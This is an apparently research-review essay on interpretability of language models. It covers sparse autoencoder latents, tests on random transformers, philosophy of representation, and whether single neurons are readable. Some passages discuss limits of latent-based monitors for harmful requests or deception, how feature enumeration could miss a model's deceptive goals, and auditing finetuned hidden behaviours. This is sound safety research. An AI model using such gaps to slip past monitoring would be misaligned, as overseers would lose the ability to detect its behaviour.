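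Ronge and colleagues selected these examples rather than sampling at random, so we can't estimate from them how often labels fail. But the examples do show that a reader can't tell whether a label is accurate just by reading it.

### Latents that fire almost everywhere

One latent in the replication is labelled "climate change" but fires on more than 96 per cent of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether *dense* latents, defined as those that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, are training errors.

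They removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma's activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore come from something in the model's own activity. Many form pairs that point in opposite directions, because one latent can represent only one direction along a line.

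Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word, and removing the pair's direction changes that uncertainty. Others, near the output, raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter.

Another group of latents may have no correct fixed label. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one side of the pair and had a language model compare the output with examples of what each side had meant. The model found 4 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 per cent when they came from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic is current, although the researchers can't exclude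 a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures. Their retraining test shows that the dense directions come from the model, but it doesn't show that each latent has its own meaning.

### Monitoring a model through its latents

These gaps matter most when someone relies on a latent to detect a problem. Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a latent labelled "harmful requests", an example from Tian and colleagues. If the dictionary also has a latent for requests about one poison, the sparsity penalty favours a general latent that does not activate on those requests. The model may still represent them as harmful, just as Gemma could spell "short" while the S latent was inactive. Chanin and colleagues give the same warning about latents for bias and deception.

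In the two-latent example, the missing information is easy to recover. The S latent's activation on "short" is 0, but the dot product of (1, 1) with its direction (1, 0) is still 1. A monitor could therefore use the dot product instead of the activation, although in a real model other directions overlap with the S latent's direction and add noise. A probe trained on labelled examples is more direct, and probes did better than latents on the spelling task. But a probe can't be trained this way to detect a kind of deception that nobody has yet seen, because there are no examples to label.

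## Untrained networks, and what shows that a model represents something

A latent that fires on exactly the texts its label describes may not reveal anything the language model has learned, because its behaviour also depends on the text, the model's architecture and the autoencoder's training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests how much these contribute on their own by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights.

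### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with three random versions of each. The first was the model saved before any training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. The third was similar but kept the trained token embeddings. None of the three can predict text. As a control, Heap and colleagues also kept the trained weights but gave each token, such as "cat", a new random vector every time it occurred.

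They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of every version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each. They then gave Llama texts with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the description alone, whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is the chance that a correctly marked text gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest Pythia model, the score curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores clearly separated their one-layer transformer from a random one.

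Llama could not explain the control's latents, even though the control had all the trained weights. Llama could explain latents well in the fully random versions, which had no trained weights but always gave each token the same vector. A high score therefore seems to depend more on tokens having stable vectors than on what the model has learned to do with them.

The descriptions can also sound more abstract than the latents are. One latent in layer 20 of a fully random network fires on the token "Stark", and its strongest examples include "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who saw only this description might conclude that the network had a concept of authority.

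Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. The input may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds a set of directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Only the directions have changed and the strengths $z$ are the same, so an autoencoder can still find them. Alternatively, random networks may create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs from noise were almost as easy to describe sparsely as those from sparse data. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Preserved structure seems to explain the readable labels better, because there is no reason to expect structure that a network creates from noise to line up with words.

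### Measures that do tell them apart

Heap and colleagues had expected the latents of trained models to be more abstract, and one of their measures supports this. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on "grow", "rise", "expand" and "swell" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. The control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

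The subject matter also makes a difference. Earlier work on chess found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the record of a game. If it isn't, a random network would have no sparse structure in its input to preserve.

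Effects on the output distinguish trained networks from random ones most directly. Removing the Arabic-script latent made a trained model's predictions of Arabic worse, but a random network makes no useful predictions to begin with. Heap and colleagues argue that average description scores don't reveal the difference between what autoencoders learn from trained models and from random ones. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models.

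### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In a later test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. It compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second had fixed random encoder weights. The third, called "soft-frozen", had decoder directions that could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

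The soft-frozen autoencoders came close to the ordinary ones. With one design, they explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary ones. With another, their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

These directions are less random than they sound. A vector of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 of the random direction and 0.6 of a direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose the second part freely. The fully frozen kinds are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse in most tests. They explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing, where the ordinary kind scored a little over 0.7. But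 fixed random directions matched learned ones, at 0.70, in a test that uses the single best latent to detect a concept such as sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of latents, since some among tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. They present all their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

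### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had compared thousands of small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a thousand comparisons of noise produce about 50 false findings.

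*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. It demonstrates the simple version on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of the model's activity correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the weak correlations, but it doesn't help when an effect is far above chance and about as large in a random network. For example, a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time looks impressive against 50 per cent for guessing, but not if the same probe reaches 78 per cent on random weights.

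The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a suitable alternative. This could be a fully random network, a model with one layer block reset (to test whether that block matters), or a checkpoint from early in training (to test when a finding first appears).

Passing such a test is still "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained model equally well. Experiments that change the model don't fully solve this problem. If two pathways can each produce a behaviour, switching off one may have no effect. This may be why removing Llama's top two English latents hardly affected its English.

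### "This text is in English" at three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models by the kind of evidence they need, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next. For example, finding that a model's activations correlate with whether a text is in English does not by itself show that changing those activations would change the model's output.

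**Association.** The researcher collects sentences in English and other languages and trains a probe on the activation vectors $h$ from one layer. With $E = 1$ for English sentences, a successful probe shows that

$$p(E \mid h) \neq p(E).$$

The researcher can conclude that English is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents it there. A probe would probably also succeed on an untrained transformer, because "the" and "of" still have stable vectors. Finding a latent labelled "English text" supports only the same conclusion. If the label predicts where the latent fires on new sentences, the latent distinguishes English from other text, but it may still have no role in the model's computation.

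**Intervention.** Next, the researcher changes the activations and observes the output. Let $Y$ be the language of the continuation. The comparison is between

$$p(Y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad\text{and}\quad p(Y),$$

where $do(h := \tilde h)$ means replacing $h$ by a chosen value $\tilde h$ and letting the rest of the model run. Suppose the researcher adds the probe's direction to the activations for French prompts, and the share of English continuations rises from 1 to 60 per cent. The researcher may conclude that this edit makes English output more likely on prompts like these. It doesn't follow that the direction is the model's only means of tracking English, or that the edit would work on poetry or computer code.

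The direction might also represent "write English next" instead of "this text is in English". The two usually occur together, but when someone asks in English for a French translation, the text so far is in English and the next word should be French. If the direction is strong while the model reads the request and weak while it writes the French, either interpretation is still possible. A request in French for an English translation would help distinguish them, because just before the first English word, the recent tokens are French and the next one is English.

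A claim at the **counterfactual** level concerns one particular case. Suppose a model answered a French message in English, and a researcher wants to know whether it would have answered in French if the English direction had been inactive. The researcher can rerun the message with the same random choices and the direction removed. If the reply is now in French, the researcher may conclude that this edit would have changed this reply, but not that it would change others.

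"The model answered in English because it represented the message as English" is a stronger claim. Testing it would require an edit that changes only the model's representation of the message's language. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, such as examples in which the researcher knows exactly what varied.

The choice of examples limits what any of these methods can establish. If all the other languages in the data use non-Latin scripts, then language and script always change together, and the researcher can't tell which one the direction tracks. Adding French sentences and Russian sentences written in Latin letters would separate the two. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

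### Must a representation be used?

Several influential philosophical accounts require more than correlation for representation. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, an internal state represents something only if it helps to control behaviour *because* of what it indicates. A thermostat's metal strip, for example, switches on the heating, and it was put there because it bends with the temperature. An identical strip in a drawer carries the same information but does not represent the temperature, because it controls nothing.

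On this view, training can do for a network what a designer does for a thermostat. A direction represents English if training strengthened the connections from it because it indicated English and this improved the network's predictions. The "Stark" latent of a random network is more like the strip in the drawer, because later layers receive its activity but nothing has shaped them to use it.

In Ruth Millikan's account, a state instead represents whatever has to be true for the part of the system that uses it to do its job. For example, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, including pellets thrown by an experimenter. Millikan would say that the signal behind the snap represents food, because snapping benefits the frog only if there is food, and that the signal therefore misrepresents the pellet as food.

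The two approaches to content can give the same direction different labels. Suppose a direction is active on texts with many common English words, and later layers use it to favour English continuations. It is also active on a French article full of English film titles. This activation is correct if we label the direction "English words", based on what triggers it, but an error if we label it "English text", based on how later layers use it. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representation in language models that combine these ideas: the activity carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activity can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires interventions, and testing the third requires cases where the activity does not match the property.

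### The weak and strong hypotheses

Even if a direction for English meets all these conditions, it doesn't follow that models represent everything this way. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis:

- The *weak* version holds that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions.
- The *strong* version holds that all, or the vast majority, do.

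More examples of directions support the weak version, which Smith accepts. They add little support for the strong version, because researchers find them with methods that look for directions.

Much work on autoencoders also assumes that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the model. Smith treats this as a separate assumption, because either could be true without the other. For example, Smith's loop counter could have its own direction in a model, as the strong version requires. But a researcher who looked through the texts that activate that direction would probably find no pattern, because the counter makes sense only as part of the procedure that uses it.

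A direction's meaning may also depend on where the model uses it. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the texts that activated them most, the same latents appeared to do something more specific. Borrowing an idea from Wittgenstein, Smith suggests that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and sees no reason to expect that use to be the same everywhere.

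A reader of the essay objected that current methods may be unable to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't understand. Smith agreed that the hypothesis is hard to test in isolation, but thought it predicts that a large, well-tuned autoencoder should converge on one true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Autoencoders trained from different seeds later learned different sets of features, which fits these doubts, though flaws in the autoencoders could also explain it.

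### Knowledge that no unit stands for

The strong version also rules out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called *tacit* knowledge, which consists only in how the system is disposed to behave. An explicit representation, by contrast, is a part of the system that stands for the thing known, like a cell in a spreadsheet.

Dennett argues that not all knowledge can be explicit. Suppose we explain a chess player's next move by saying that the player pictures the board. We then have to explain how the player chooses a move on the pictured board, which is much the same problem. If the player uses a stored rule about knights, something must apply the rule, and that ability can't always be another stored rule. At some point the system must work in the right way without following one.

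Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses a move because a very deep search gave better results on average, there may be no unit that represents the reason. Smith would be surprised to find such a search inside a language model, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible in a computer. Llama's calendar arithmetic is more relevant. The sum 14 is explicit, since researchers could copy it from one prompt to another. But the 28 neurons that do most of the adding seem to carry out the method without representing it.

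This possibility weakens one argument about dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionary lacked latents for many of the London boroughs that Claude could name, and inferred that it was missing features. Smith replies that the inference is valid only if a model must have a linear representation for everything it knows. The missing boroughs show that the dictionary is an incomplete list of what Claude knows, but not that a larger dictionary would contain the rest.

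### Checking every feature for safety

The difference between the two versions matters most for *enumerative safety*, a plan that Elhage and colleagues suggested in "Toy Models of Superposition" to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. The weak version is enough to find a single problem. If a model has a direction for deceiving users, and experiments confirm what it does, researchers have found something worrying even if they have missed much else.

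Researchers need much more to conclude that a model is safe because nothing on the list is dangerous. First, the strong version must be true, meaning that every relevant disposition has a direction. Otherwise, even a perfect list could omit one. Second, each entry must have one fixed meaning, so that researchers can judge it by itself. Otherwise, an entry that looks harmless in most texts could have a different role in the case that matters. Third, the dictionary must contain all the directions, which no existing dictionary does.

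A search through a model's features is likely to miss some goals. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, although nothing inside them represents that aim and the pattern results from many separate behaviours. A model could pursue a goal in the same way, and someone checking its features one by one would find only the separate behaviours, each of which might look unremarkable. Failing to find a goal would therefore not rule one out, though Smith does not show that any current model has such a goal.

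### Are latents the parts of word meanings?

A related philosophical dispute concerns what latents reveal about meaning in language. According to *holism*, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar meanings close together. Latents suggest a rival picture in which "king" is a sum of parts such as *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. Grindrod (2026) concludes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that this picture doesn't defeat holism.

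One argument for the rival is that an autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector by adding latents together, so the latents must be its parts. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical, so we could rebuild many words from a shared stock. But the strips are parts of the printed shapes, and we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean. Likewise, rebuilding an activation vector from latents doesn't make the latents parts of its meaning.

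Grindrod then looks at the latents active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four latents from the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues made a noticeable contribution. The strongest was for "grow" and its forms. The others were for words ending in "-ing", for words that predict "me" or "myself", and for verbs connected with the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the first contains nearly all of the word's meaning and leaves that meaning unanalysed. Other latents are very specific, such as one for air conditioning systems and one for aviation regulations. A dictionary of 34 million latents has far more entries than a language model's vocabulary has tokens, so it is hardly a small stock of basic meanings.

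Grindrod therefore treats latents as additional items alongside words, related to them and to one another by similarity. Holism can accommodate them as new points in the same network, provided that they are countable, which is not guaranteed because there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod replies that most directions in between mean nothing. For example, we wouldn't expect there to be a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning.

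That is plausible for salt, but less so for character counts and years, which models place along curves where the points in between also have meanings. Grindrod allows for some continuous cases, such as how tall a person must be to count as "tall". For these, the number of latents depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the curve, so a holist would need another way to decide how many points the network contains.

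## The return to single neurons in 2026

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they had concluded that a model's neurons mix too many meanings to be interpreted individually. In the autumn of 2026, several groups reported that most neurons in current language models can be interpreted this way. If so, a unit with one meaning can be part of the model itself, and researchers can find it without training a second network.

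### Why researchers had given up on neurons

The case against neurons had built up over a decade. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces it to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

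The scores from 2023 were worse. The typical neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project that had a language model explain neurons found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons for giving up on single neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and they seemed to spread facts over many neurons.

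Some researchers continued to study single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the units behind a model's answers and found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of autoencoder latents. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) still describes the question of whether neurons work as well as latents as unsettled, because Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoder latents on measures of interpretability.

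### One output vector, two signs

The neurons described so far take one dot product and output zero if the result is negative. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use *gated* neurons, often of a type called SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, known as the gate and the up-projection, and multiplies their results:

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

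The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream. SiLU leaves a large positive $g$ almost unchanged and turns a very negative one into nearly zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron does much at all, and when the gate is open, $u$ determines the sign. With gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), for example:

| Input | $g$ | $u$ | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
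| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| (4, −3) | 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| (−4, 3) | −4 | 3 | −0.2 |

The vector $w_{\text{down}}$ is the same for every input. The first input adds 11.8 times that vector to the stream, the second subtracts the same amount, and the third has almost no effect.

Different inputs produce the two signs. With the gate open, the activation is close to $gu$, and

$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

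A large positive activation therefore needs an input with a large component along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and a large negative one needs a large component along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, and so treats every neuron as two units, one for each sign. A researcher who analyzed both signs together would record two meanings for a neuron that has one meaning per sign.

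### The car in the dog neurons, reread

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. That evidence was a circuit he and Chris Olah had found in InceptionV1, in which a car neuron's information seemed to pass into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for such storage. If no later neuron recovers the car, there is little reason to say that the network stored it.

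The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, but 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

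Cammarata's small networks combined related things, which fits poorly with the superposition account of InceptionV1. That account predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do show superposition, but the inputs in the basic experiments were independent random numbers, so there were no related inputs to merge. In further experiments with correlated inputs, the networks sometimes merged these into one direction when they were short of dimensions.

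The central estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata calls each sign of a neuron a *pole* and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron grows during training by adding cases close to those it already covers. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated to anyone who sees only the trained neuron. Under recursive generalization, the cases that share a neuron show what the model learned to treat as similar. They would reveal little about the model under superposition, because many other groupings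 would have worked almost as well.

But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so it is easy to invent such a history for a fully trained neuron. Watching the neuron develop during training gives much better evidence. Cammarata did this with the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that their responses spread to similar things.

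Superposition can still occur when a network has to compress what it computes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple stories, with wide MLP layers in which only a few neurons could be active at once. Its neurons scored 43 per cent higher on automated interpretability than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, the compression led to superposition. The model is tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in Qwen.

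### Which activations count

A month later, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

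This result bears on the low scores of 2023, when Bricken and colleagues deliberately rated weak activations as well as strong ones. Tigges and colleagues argue, in effect, that the strongest activations are the ones that matter, because they find that neurons exert most of their influence on later computation above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd. But an average loss can hide a large change in a rare behaviour, so a weak activation could still be important on particular texts.

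To study a neuron's function, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

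They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, and was 95 per cent accurate when the alternatives were random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations, and recovered 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of what it was possible to recover.
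- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure does not show that the descriptions are precise. Even the vague description "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages. Testing the narrower description "Colorado" would require a comparison with passages about other states, such as Utah. The simulation is a harder test because it uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and errors in those predictions affect the model's output.

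### One neuron for a password cracker and a Gospel

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked instead what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They used a tool called the J-lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why this matters. It adds "John" on both a prompt about a tool for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged by these inputs alone, it would look like a textbook polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

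In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This differs from earlier results partly because they count a neuron's meanings by its effects rather than its inputs. A gated neuron can fire on any number of different inputs, but it has only one output vector, which it can add or subtract, so counting by effects will usually give fewer meanings. However, the method does not guarantee that this one vector will rarely combine unrelated concepts, so that part of the result is an empirical finding.

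They also address the two other reasons for giving up on neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with tools that need training. They chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add, without labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This pattern makes sense if neurons are cleaner in what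 they add than in what activates them, since detection depends on the activations and steering on the output vector.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had finetuned into models. A classifier needs examples of the behaviour it detects, so a method that works without examples is useful even if it is less accurate.

### Latents that turn out to be neurons

If neurons are good units, a sparse dictionary might relearn them. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for "neuron features", their term for latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these latents typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activations but a much smaller share of the dictionary.

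Their clearest result came from training pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, some 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. With a million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each neuron's positive and negative signs are counted separately, so enlarging the dictionary thirtyfold yielded roughly as many stable latents as the layer has neurons. But just under half of those 22,000 latents matched a neuron, so the stable latents and the neurons are far from identical.

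Some of the apparent instability in the model's concepts may have come from a flaw in the training. In one of the two training set-ups, latents that didn't match a neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Two runs with different starting points would therefore end up with different directions for these latents.

Well-known findings from dictionaries also held for neurons. Of eight latents that peak at particular character positions in a line, seven tracked the activity of a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of latents that matched the known arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

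But dictionaries also contained concepts that single neurons lacked. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the example that most strongly activated the best unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 per cent of phrases when the unit was a latent and for almost none when it was a neuron. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons and had no neuron just for red. Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons did isolate red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far Gemma itself uses such combinations. The same doubt applies to "blue square" in the model of coloured shapes.

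### Thresholds, model size and the choice of text

The claim that most neurons have one meaning depends on how weak an activation researchers are willing to examine and how different two things must be to count as separate meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when they looked only at the strongest activations, but clearly harder when the examples came from the whole range. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. Whether these count as exceptions may depend on whether the researcher takes the neuron's meaning to be "the *Titanic*" or "the age of steamships".

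Cammarata accepts that the 90 per cent figure depends on these choices and doesn't think the exact number matters much. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The two figures measure different things, because a neuron can have several jobs without their combination being arbitrary.

A group writing under the name inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. For each of 23 open models, they measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

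| Gemma 3 model | Share kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The share of neurons to keep falls by less than half while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number to keep grows about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of the largest model by reading its neurons would still require accounting for 286,000 activations, even though the low percentage makes the model's computation seem simple.

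They also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons are included in the count, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough.

The router may also make neurons look more selective, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens routed to that expert and so have fewer chances to respond to something unexpected. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from how the tokens were grouped. The group has not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

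The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised a related worry about the texts Goodfire used. An explanation of a model is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and ordinary text contains few of them. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and odd tokens known to make models malfunction. A neuron that responds only to Colorado in ordinary writing might behave differently on these inputs.

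### Readable neurons and groups of neurons

Even if single neurons are readable, many behaviours depend on several at once. Goodfire illustrated this with a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much such a demonstration establishes, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In one experiment, setting the group to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the group's values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no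 effect either. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about specific cities.

On two-step riddles like the one about Scar, the results were closer to Goodfire's. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle, and the answer usually shifted to the intermediate one, here "Simba". The full group was rarely necessary. Four to eight neurons were enough for the *Lion King* riddle, depending on the model. In many other riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the model's preference. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. The experiments show that an effect on the answer doesn't identify what a group represents, and that "the neurons for Simba" may not be a unique set.

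In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They used ten million prompts to find neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were often important together, then tested the groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six changed most predictions substantially. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. Keeping only this group and four neurons that are important on a large share of all text left most predictions nearly intact.

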